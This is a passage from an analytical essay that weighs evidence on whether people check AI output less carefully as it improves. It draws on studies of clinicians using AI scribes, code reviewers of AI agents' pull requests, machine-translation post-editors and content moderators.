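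These findings don't contradict Biro's, because clinicians can reject or rewrite a draft without checking whether it is correct. In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts, so they may have discarded some accurate ones for being too long. Low use protects patients, because errors in unused drafts never reach them. But that protection will weaken if drafts become more appealing faster than they become more accurate.

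### The same physicians over a year

To find out whether checking erodes, researchers need to follow the same clinicians as they gain experience with a scribe, or as the scribe improves. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin followed 1,868 physicians at a US health network that introduced Abridge. Compared with their first month, physicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-drafted note after two to five months, and about 12 points more likely after six to twelve months. They also accepted more of the text unchanged and rated the notes slightly higher. Aslim and colleagues call this "deepening reliance".

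The increase in accepted text may have been small, because the paper also describes acceptance as stable at 80% to 90%. That figure covers only the drafts physicians kept. In the paper's summary data, they kept the draft in 29% of sessions, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean they approved most of what the scribe wrote.

Growing reliance could mean that physicians checked less, or that they learned to conduct visits in a way that produced better drafts, for instance by saying a diagnosis aloud. The software may also have improved, since Abridge releases new models after clinicians have tested them. The study measured how much text physicians kept and how they rated it, but not how many errors they caught.

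Over the same period, physicians spent less time writing notes and saw five or six more patients a month. TechTarget reports a concern that when managers expect scribes to make clinicians more efficient, workloads may increase and leave less protected time for review. The figures from this network are consistent with that concern, but also with better drafts needing less work.

Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant, although that share would also rise if the drafts improved.

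None of these studies measured whether the same clinicians caught a smaller share of errors as their scribe improved, so they don't test the claim that verification erodes. The pilot at Davis lasted two months, and the most reliable estimates in the JAMA study extend only five months after adoption. A hospital could test the claim by rechecking signed notes against the recordings, but it might have to act quickly, because the network Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days.

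## Programmers reviewing code written by AI agents

GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, stores a public record of each review, so researchers can follow one programmer from their first review of an AI agent's work to their hundredth. They can see what the reviewer decided and wrote, but not how carefully the reviewer read the code.

### What a code review leaves behind

When a programmer or an AI agent opens a pull request, the reviewer sees the old and new lines of code, a description of the change and the results of automated tests. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, then approve the change, ask for revisions, or leave a general comment without deciding. The author may revise the code and ask for another round. Someone then merges the change into the main code or closes the request.

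GitHub records the verdicts, the comments and the time of each step, but not when the reviewer started reading, so researchers can't separate the time the code spent waiting for review from the time the reviewer spent reading it.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests and reports that 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewers can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, but 509 of the approvals came faster than anyone could have read the code. In the same projects, wordless approvals were 8.5 percentage points more common than in 2022. Reviewsaur sells software that quizzes programmers on code changes, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Its figures cover code written by people as well as by AI agents.

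### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people review code from AI agents. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex submitted to fairly popular open-source projects. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and sorted each person's reviews by date. The 11,429 reviews span January to July 2025.

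| | Reviewers' first tenth of reviews | Reviewers' last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. In most of the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict.

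The table compares each reviewer's earliest and latest reviews, where the difference is largest. Between the first and second halves of the record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

The reviewers had not become more lenient about code in general. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written changes and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, they approved only 29.1% of the human-written changes, about ten points below the rate for agents.

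Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect code less closely after many uneventful approvals. They also consider that reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, or may have felt pressure from a growing backlog to approve code.

### Better code or weaker checking?

The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more errors. All four main agents received updates during 2025.

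Suppose that every request for revisions means the reviewer found a real error, and that reviewers at first found 80% of errors. Then 14% of the early changes contained an error, and 2.8% passed review with an error still in them. If the agents later made half as many errors and reviewers still found 80% of them, requests for revisions would fall by half, as they did, and 1.4% of changes would pass review with an error. If the agents didn't improve and reviewers found only 40% of errors, requests would also fall by half, but 8.4% of changes would pass review with an error.

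The fall in comments doesn't prove that verification has eroded. Yu and colleagues point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as deeply. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer has less to say about a change with nothing wrong in it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer should also spend less time looking for them.

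The comparison with human-written code has a similar limit. It is evidence against reviewers having become more lenient overall, but if agents' code improved and people's didn't, reviewers should have become more approving of only the agents' code.

A better argument for habituation is that, in Yu and colleagues' statistical models, approval rose with the number of agent changes a person had already reviewed and hardly at all with the date. If improved agents explained the trend, approval should have risen with the date. However, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, because experience grows with time and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Experience may also have improved the code, since many programmers review changes that they asked an agent to write, and they could have learned to give it clearer instructions or more suitable tasks.

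The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues infer that requests spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading, but they measured only the two combined. A longer queue could mean that reviewers were overloaded, as they suggest, or that programmers put off the agents' routine changes until the afternoon and then read them properly.

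### Fewer changes merged without a reviewer

A different dataset shows oversight growing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. They note that this trend is the opposite of the habituation result.

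Both trends can be real, because how often people review agents' code is separate from what they do when they review it. Suppose people review 50 of every 100 changes and leave one comment per review. Later they review 86 and leave an average of 0.79 comments per review. That is 21% fewer comments per review, but the total rises from 50 to about 68. The two studies also cover different periods. The habituation data end in July 2025, around the time the share of unreviewed changes began to fall.

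In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, human reviewers also took 11.8% more rounds of back-and-forth on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). This seems inconsistent with widespread rubber-stamping, although the extra rounds could as easily reflect worse code as closer reading.

Some of the extra rounds may consist of instructions rather than criticism. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) sorted people's review comments by their wording. In projects with both agent-written and human-written code, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. An agent can act on a command within minutes, so a reviewer may ask for three small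 revisions one at a time where they would have sent a colleague one long list.

Reviewers may also be choosing where to focus their effort. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with convincing tests and had a person responsible for it. They described deferring or rejecting changes that lacked these things. These are self-reports, but they suggest another reason why the average number of comments could fall without reviewers neglecting the riskiest code. Some companies have made such sorting official. Meta, for example, automatically approves low-risk changes.

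### Who counts as a reviewer

When a programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, a researcher could count this as a human reviewing an agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written changes had been examined only by the person who invoked the agent. Agent-written code received more independent review than human-written code when they counted that person as an independent reviewer, and less when they didn't.

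The choice of projects matters as much. Duma and colleagues also used AIDev but included changes nobody had reviewed. The table below, calculated from their counts, separates reviews by AI from those involving a person.

| Changes | No review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all projects | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
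| Human-written, same projects | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the projects that appear in both the agent-written and human-written samples, people reviewed almost the same share of each kind of change. They reviewed 6% of agent-written changes without an AI reviewer, compared with 17% of human-written ones. Across all the projects, people seem to review very little of the agents' code, but many of those projects are absent from the human-written sample.

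Even the figures for human-written code differ widely between studies. About 14% of human-written changes in Agarwal and colleagues' sample were merged without human review, while 69% of those in Duma and colleagues' matched projects had no human reviewer. A gap this large must come from which projects the researchers sampled, whether they included changes that were never merged, and what they counted as a review. It is also much larger than the rise in approvals in the habituation study, so a trend within one dataset is more informative than a comparison of levels between two.

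### When another AI does the reviewing

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated changes.

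An agent that misunderstood the requirements when writing the code could misunderstand them again when reviewing it. A second agent from another company might help, but only if it makes different mistakes.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) compared what happened to agent-written changes after human review and after AI review. AI reviewers working alone never formally approved changes or requested revisions, so the comparison used changes that had received only comments.

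| Who commented | Changes | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI shouldn't replace human reviewers, but the table doesn't establish that the AI reviews were worse. A change may have attracted only AI comments because nobody on the project wanted it, and it would then probably have gone unmerged whoever reviewed it. Review also succeeds when a faulty change is closed, but closing it lowers the merge rate.

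They suspected that irrelevant comments had led people to abandon changes. Using keywords for problems such as crashes and security flaws, they found that on 60% of the 98 closed changes, fewer than a third of the AI's comments raised a serious issue. But they didn't score the comments on merged changes, and those may have been just as irrelevant. Another study they cite is more telling. It found that programmers acted on 60% of human review comments and on between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI tools. Those tools are now old, and current models are much stronger.

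*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents have made human review redundant. It cites research in which agents' comments on defects were comparable to those of trained human reviewers, and says that mandatory human review creates "the appearance of assurance" while slowing everything down. If reviewers approve code without reading it, their approval does add little but delay. But the argument also requires evidence that agents catch the errors that matter in a particular company's code, which neither merge rates nor the quality of comments measures.

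### Faros's company data

Open-source projects rely heavily on volunteers, who may review code differently from paid staff. Faros has records from 22,000 developers at client companies, but it sells software for monitoring engineering teams and their use of AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing managers problems that they need its software to see.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merging without any review by a person or an agent rose 31.3% in the high-use quarters. This is an increase from an unstated starting level, not the share of changes that went unreviewed. If the figure refers to the number of unreviewed changes, part of the increase is due to volume, because changes merged per developer also rose 16.2%. The unreviewed share would then have risen by about 13%.

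The median wait for a first review rose by 157%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%. These times come from project-management tools such as Jira, which record how long a task stays at each stage, including hours when nobody is working on it.

Reviewers also left 25% more comments per change, but the changes were 51% larger, so comments per line fell by roughly 17%. Neither figure is reliable evidence of how closely people reviewed the code, because AI agents had gone from reviewing no changes to reviewing 25% of them, and Faros couldn't separate the agents' comments from people's. Fewer than 1% of the changes came from agents working without human initiation, so these figures mostly describe programmers who used AI and then submitted the work themselves.

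A few months later, Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reported results from a newer dataset. An incident here is a failure in software already in use, such as an outage.

| Change between low and high AI use | Earlier dataset | Later dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Bugs per change | +28.7% | +43.9% |
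| Incidents per change | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |

Unreviewed merges grew faster in the later data than in the earlier data, but incidents per change rose far less. This weakens the case that skipped reviews caused the earlier surge in incidents. Teams may have learned which changes they could safely leave unreviewed, or the AI tools may have improved. However, bugs per change rose more than before, so the later data don't show an improvement in quality on every measure.

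The 242.7% rise in incidents per change deserves little weight. If monthly incidents rose by 58% over the same period, the number of changes must have fallen by more than half, but developers were merging more changes. The two incident figures may well describe different companies, because Faros includes any measure that at least six companies supply.

In the later data, total incidents more than doubled even though each change was only slightly more likely to lead to one. Faros attributes the increase to the greater number of changes.

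### More code for the same reviewers

Having more code to review can make checking worse even if no one trusts AI too much. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to review 20 code changes, or half an hour for each. One change in ten contains an error, which takes an average of ten minutes to find. By Lijo's search curve, the reviewer catches 95% of the errors and misses about five in a year of 50 working weeks.

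The team then adopts AI and submits 30 changes a week of the same quality. If the company gives the reviewer 15 hours a week, each change still gets half an hour, and missed errors rise in proportion to the number of changes, to between seven and eight a year. If the reviewer still has ten hours, each change gets 20 minutes, the share of errors caught falls to 86%, and about 20 errors a year get through. Most of the extra errors come from not adding review time.

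*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that each Meta developer submitted 51% more changes than a year earlier, while the share that received a timely review fell. Reviewsaur found that the busiest reviewer in a project handled 47% more code than in 2022. Some employers demand more volume. One company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

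The largest study of companies suggests that many do add review time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from the analytics company Jellyfish to compare firms that adopted AI at different dates, which helps separate the effect of AI from general trends. The August version covers 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

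*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from a November version covering 655 firms. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. Dividing the increase in review labour by the increase in pull requests gives about 6% more labour per pull request, and labour per line of code hardly changed. On these estimates, reviewers did much more work in total but gave each piece of code about as much attention as before. The 58.5% increase in how long reviews took probably reflects extra rounds and waiting more than extra reading.

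The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff, who had argued days earlier that most teams drift into rubber-stamping, withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He still points out that firms paying for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined, and that bug reports don't capture outages. The rise in revisions could mean that reviewers became stricter, or that the submitted code was worse, as Chen and Stratton assume in their model.

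Longer reviews make AI look less valuable when managers measure how quickly software reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in writing code shrink before release because people later in the process can't keep up. An employer who wants to keep those gains can hire or train reviewers, make changes easier to check, or let more code through unread. Woodruff notes that a dashboard would show the same result whether review was sped up carefully or carelessly.

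### Experiments with faulty code

Programmers say they are stricter when reviewing AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of the 239-person survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. About 44% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The reviewers on GitHub in mid-2025 nevertheless approved agents' changes more often than people's.

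Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of which were incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

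Two smaller experiments did find that labels affected how people reviewed code. In one, 37 students accepted code slightly less often when they believed a machine had written it, though the label referred to an older kind of repair tool. In the other, which had 28 participants, those told that an AI had written the code put more effort into certain kinds of checking.

None of these experiments followed reviewers for months or varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether programmers miss more errors as agents improve. Changes at Faros's client companies have grown much larger with AI use. If they have also become more complex, Singh and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers could catch a smaller share of the errors, even if they are as suspicious of the code as before.

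## Translators correcting machine translation

Unlike the researchers who tested programmers on faulty code, translation researchers have deliberately varied the quality of drafts by giving professionals output from better and worse systems. Their studies come closest to testing whether people check less well as drafts improve.

### From source text to delivery

A post-editor works with the source, the machine translation and the final version. The software usually shows the source and the machine translation side by side, one segment (often a sentence) at a time. The instructions for linguists in *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of post-edited translations, first tell them to compare these two texts, then list typical machine errors, such as word order copied from the source. Sometimes a second translator, called a reviser, compares the corrected text with the source before delivery.

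ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, defines two levels of service in its 2017 edition, as issued by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2017). Full post-editing aims for a result comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only for a text people can understand. The standard uses "revision" only for comparing a translation with its source. "Verification" means that a project manager confirms the job meets its specifications, so a translation can pass verification without a second person having read it against the original.

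The 2017 edition of ISO 18587 states that no machine's output equals human translation and that quality therefore still depends on the post-editor. That edition remains in force, but the German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft replacement in September 2026 and took comments until 11 November. The draft's contents list includes a separate section on revision, which the 2017 edition lacks, and an annex on non-human translation that covers generative AI and large language models. According to Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, the new version will also put more emphasis on customer requirements and help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

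### What edit distance measures

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn the machine's draft into the final text. *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016) uses a common version called HTER, which counts the words someone inserted, deleted, replaced or moved and divides the total by the length of the final text.

Suppose a French lease gives the tenant 13 days to pay, and the machine writes, "The tenant must pay the rent within 30 days of the invoice." A post-editor who corrects the number changes one word in 12, for an edit distance of 8%. Another misses the error but changes "must" to "is required to", which counts as three edits in a sentence of 14 words, or 21%. The second post-editor appears to have done more work but left the wrong deadline in the translation.

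Researchers and agencies often use edit distance to measure effort. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017) points out that edit distance misses changes a translator makes and then reverses, and that a correction with few edits can still take a lot of thought. In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, two of the nine translators had almost the same edit distance (an HTER of about 50%), but one took 3.0 seconds per word and the other 6.3, partly because the slower one kept rewriting passages before settling on a version.

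The slowest translator made relatively few changes but left the editing window more than 100 times per text on average, probably to look things up online. Looking up a term that turns out to be correct is a form of checking, but it doesn't increase edit distance.

### Paying by the word, the hour or the edit

Some agencies have nevertheless used edit distance to set pay. An article from the American Translators Association (ATA) called it probably the most transparent available measure, since anyone can compare the draft with the final text. *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from the language industry trade association GALA, reports that the use of edit distance has grown as more translation software includes it, but warns against relying on it alone.

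It is still a minority practice. In surveys from 2018 and 2019 that the trade publication Slator summarised, 57% of post-editors and about 40 of 56 agencies said they charged per source word, and 25% of post-editors charged by the hour. *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?*, a trade report reposted on a forum, cites a 2024 survey in which 87% of language companies relied on per-word prices for their services in general. The report describes edit-distance pricing as a topic of discussion at industry events.

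*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of 370 freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, provides the best recent figures on post-editing pay. Belgian freelancers gave 79 examples of post-editing for agencies, and in 63 of them the agency paid per source word. Less than a fifth of the examples involved payment by edit distance. In Switzerland, freelancers who worked directly for clients mostly charged by the hour. Girletti and Lefer also cite a focus group of eight British language companies, which considered hourly and edit-distance rates the least useful.

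A translator paid per word earns the same for a sentence whether or not they compare it with the source, so each minute of checking lowers their hourly income. Under edit-distance pay, they earn more for changing a sentence than for confirming that it is right. Hourly pay comes closest to paying for checking. Most freelancers in both countries preferred it for post-editing, partly because it covers the extra time that poor drafts take.

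A per-word price can also depend on measured time. The translation company Translated bases its rates on "time to edit", the time professionals need to check and correct a machine's suggestion. In its example, a translator who handles 600 words an hour earns €24. If better drafts raise that to 900 words, the translator earns €30, and the price per word drops from 4 cents to about 3.3. The company presents this as sharing the gains from better technology. But if the average time falls because translators check less, the rate could fall too, and a translator who still checked every sentence would earn less for the same work.

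### Nine deliberately different systems

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's 2016 experiment is dated because it used phrase-based translation, which assembled sentences from fragments of existing translations, but its design is still useful. The researchers built nine English–Spanish systems, each trained on half as much text as the one before, and hired nine professional translators for a fixed fee. Each translator corrected translations of the same four news texts, with sentences from all nine systems mixed together.

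They rated the systems with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation. They then counted the errors left after post-editing and set a minimum quality score for each sentence.

| System that wrote the draft | BLEU | Editing time per word | Final sentences below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 30.4 | 4.1 seconds | 11% |
| Sixth best | 27.9 | 4.4 seconds | 7% |
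| Worst | 24.9 | 5.0 seconds | 24% |

Editing time fell by about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%, for each extra BLEU point. The translators spent longest on the worst drafts and still left the most errors in them. The best system didn't lead to the worst final texts, which suggests that good drafts didn't make these translators careless enough to cancel out the improvement. But the sixth-best system led to the translations with the fewest errors, and only the difference between it and the worst system was statistically significant.

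### Thirty-two professionals and neural drafts

By 2021, most translation companies had adopted neural systems, which produce much more fluent text than earlier ones. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested 13 neural systems with 15 English–Czech post-editors and 17 revisers. The texts were news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Some documents came without a draft translation, and others came with a finished human translation that looked like any other draft. The systems are now several generations old, so the study's figures are historical too.

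Better systems led to fewer edits, but not reliably to faster work. Drafts from Google's system, which had the highest BLEU score (37.6), took 4.5 seconds per word to edit. Drafts from a research system that scored 37.4 took 8.0 seconds, and those from the lowest-scoring system (25.4) took 5.1. Translating from scratch took 6.0. Only one person edited each system's version of a given document, so a slow translator could have made a good system look bad. The researchers also had to guess which long pauses were breaks, and capped thinking time at ten seconds per word.

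The post-editors changed even the human translations, though less than the machine translations, so some of their edits to the machine drafts were probably matters of taste.

Given these times, the usual discount for post-editing looks steep. Girletti and Lefer found that Belgian agencies paid about 40% less per word for it than for translation. A translator who needs six seconds per word from scratch would have to post-edit at 3.6 seconds per word to earn as much per hour. None of the 13 systems in the Czech experiment got the average below 4.1. Current systems may well do better, and the prices come from a different market. But where the drafts don't save enough time to offset the discount, translators can protect their income only by reading less carefully.

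The quality of the final text had no significant relationship with BLEU either. The revisers marked errors in the post-edited translations and rated their severity. Drafts from better systems didn't consistently end up with fewer or milder errors. Since the revisers could have missed some errors, this is weaker evidence than an independent audit would give.

Zouhar and colleagues also included one system's raw output in the revisers' files. Revisers rated its errors about three times as severe as those in the same system's output after post-editing, so post-editing had clearly helped. Yet revisers changed the raw output much less than post-editors had, and less than they changed some translations that a colleague had already corrected. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the raw output scored 0.92 against its revised version, while the same system's output scored 0.80 against its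 post-edited version. The revisers had been told to correct only true errors, not matters of taste, which could explain the difference. They could also have missed errors that a post-editor would have caught. Nobody checked the texts after revision, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Fewer errors, and a smaller share caught

Neither experiment calculated the detection rate (s). *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) comes closest to doing so. In 2014, a group of 43 Japanese students corrected an older Google system's translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In 2017, a similar group of 28 students corrected the new neural system's translation of the same passage.

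| | Older draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Left in the final text | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Perceived effort (translating unaided = 100) | 75 | 79 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors than in 2014 but handed in much better translations. Because the draft had only ten errors, they could have corrected as few as 31% before the result was as bad as in 2014. At the earlier rate of 77.7%, they would have left 2.2 errors instead of 3.2, so the lower rate left about one more major error in each text.

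This doesn't show that the students checked less carefully, since they reported about as much effort as the earlier group. Yamada suggests that errors in neural machine translation are harder to correct because they resemble human errors. If so, equally careful students would correct fewer of them. The two groups also came from different universities, and the correction rate would count an error as missed even if a student noticed it but didn't know how to fix it.

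Professional translators also leave errors in. Yamada cites a study of English–Italian translations in which post-editors corrected 85% of the machine's errors. The text became more fluent, but a relatively high number of errors of meaning remained.

### Why post-editors accept wrong translations

In 2017, Picinini and Ueffing's eBay study *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* looked for machine errors that a post-editor had accepted. The post-editor corrected English–Portuguese product descriptions totalling about 15,000 words, and a second expert then produced a reference version. The post-editor had accepted about 18 machine errors per 1,000 words. In one, "parent and child" had become "father and son". In another, "the bar", meaning lawyers, had been translated as a place that serves drinks.

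Picinini and Ueffing wanted to count only errors that the post-editor had read and accepted, so they first searched for places where the post-editor had stopped working properly. They plotted the average edit distance over 30 segments at a time and found two stretches with unusually few edits. When they read both, only one contained segments the post-editor had neglected, so a low edit distance was a good reason to check a stretch but not enough to show that work had been skipped.

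The count covers only one post-editor and an old system, and nobody translated the same descriptions without machine translation, so some of the 18 errors might have occurred anyway. A finished text also can't show whether the person considered an error and accepted it or never noticed it.

Eye tracking can help with that last question because it can distinguish a translator who rereads a wrong word several times and leaves it from one whose eyes never stop there. They have different problems, though both produce the same unedited sentence. In *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra recorded the eye movements and keystrokes of European Commission translators as they looked for errors in neural machine translations and in versions that someone had already post-edited. The experiment was based on an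 analysis of the Commission's real translations.

Subject knowledge also matters. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct English–French machine translations of scientific abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of researchers in the field, who mostly corrected abstracts of their own papers. The other, which they call translators, also included linguists and students. The two groups' results differed significantly, particularly in terminology and fluency, and Minder, Mestivier and Kübler stress the importance of subject knowledge in specialised translation.

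The researchers compared the groups on the same 24 abstracts, so harder texts can't explain the difference. An author knows what the abstract is supposed to say and may notice a wrong technical term that a translator would have to look up. But the translators' group had only four people, so one or two unusual ones could have greatly affected the comparison.

### Highlighted words and planted errors

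The largest recent experiment, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), tested checking more directly by planting errors. In it, 24 professional translators post-edited social media posts and biomedical abstracts that one neural system had translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Some of them saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights came from a trained error detector, from the translation system's own uncertainty, or from words that earlier translators had changed. Another 18 professional translators helped prepare the highlights or judge the results.

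| Source of highlights | Text changed, Italian | Text changed, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 10% |
| System's own uncertainty | 13% | 11% |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 9% |

The Italian translators changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while the Dutch translators changed about a third less. A manager who used edits to measure checking would conclude that the highlights had made the Italian team more careful and the Dutch team less careful.

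Independent translators then scored a sample of the results. Post-editing improved the drafts in every condition, usually by nearly as much as the scale allowed. Highlights neither changed the overall scores markedly nor made editing consistently faster. Translators who worked quickly improved the drafts about as much as those who worked slowly, so speed alone didn't indicate poor checking.

The result was different for the 13 critical errors that Sarti and colleagues had planted, for instance by removing "no" from a statement that a medical study had found no significant differences. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. The average quality score didn't show this because a missing "no" is a tiny part of a long text. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several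 called them distracting.

These differences are uncertain because only three translators worked with each kind of highlight in each language. The experiment also can't show whether translators would have caught a smaller share of the planted errors in better drafts, because every draft came from the same system.

### Drafts from language models

Both recent experiments used dedicated translation systems. QE4PE used an open-source one, and Minder and colleagues used DeepL, eTranslation and Systran. Neither experiment tested a general-purpose large language model. Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the errors when they moved to neural machine translation, and it remains unsettled whether post-editors would correct a still smaller share in a language model's drafts.

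Final texts could improve even if translators corrected fewer errors. If a language model's translation of the Steve Jobs passage contained three major errors, a student who corrected none of them would hand in a text about as good as the average student's in 2017. Those errors might be acceptable in an encyclopedia article, but not in a lease if one of them was a wrong payment deadline.

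## Content moderators working from AI labels

In content moderation, the AI's draft is only a label, such as "hate speech" or "no violation". A moderator can accept it with one click, so there are no edits to count, and the click looks the same whether the moderator studied the post or barely glanced at it.

### From flagged post to decision

Software scans new posts and estimates how likely each one is to break a rule. Users report other posts. The software may act on a post or send it to a human moderator. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, reports that Meta decides which posts are most urgent by factors such as severity, likely spread and the likelihood of a violation.

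The moderator then confirms or overturns the suggested label, or decides without one. The employer may set a target for the seconds per decision or for the share of decisions an auditor agrees with.

Even careful people disagree about some posts. In 2023, Meta's software flagged a video from Pakistan 45 times. The video showed a politician calling for the hanging of public officials, himself included. One reviewer thought it broke Meta's rules and another thought it didn't. Specialists then decided it didn't, and Meta's Oversight Board, an expert panel that hears selected cases, agreed.

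A moderator's decision can also affect the AI's later labels. When a Meta reviewer finds a violation, the reviewer's label becomes training data for the model. If the reviewer simply accepted a wrong label, the next version of the model trains on the mistake.

### Meeting an accuracy target without checking

A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show that moderators checked its labels. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can perform well by merely complying with a highly accurate AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on that advice. A moderator who sees the label from the start records no first decision to compare with it.

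An accuracy target doesn't solve this problem once the AI is good. Suppose a careful moderator catches 80% of wrong labels but mistakenly overturns 3% of right ones, while a colleague accepts every label unread.

| Wrong labels (q) | Accuracy of the careful moderator | Accuracy of the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.3% | 90% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2% | 96.7% | 98% |

The colleague misses a 95% target when q is 10% but meets it when q is 5%. When q is below about 3.6%, the colleague is the more accurate of the two, and much faster.

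A wrong label that leaves a threat online may do far more harm than one that removes a joke, but an overall accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally. If every mistake did the same harm, the platform would be right to prefer the colleague, or to save the salary and let the AI decide.

### When the suggested label is wrong

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge posts when an AI's suggestion is wrong. Their 450 participants acted as users reporting illegal posts under German law, rather than as professional moderators. Each saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the law each illegal post broke.

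One group of 150 saw a single law highlighted, with a short reason. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws, with none highlighted. The remaining 150 worked without AI. In both AI groups, the AI's advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

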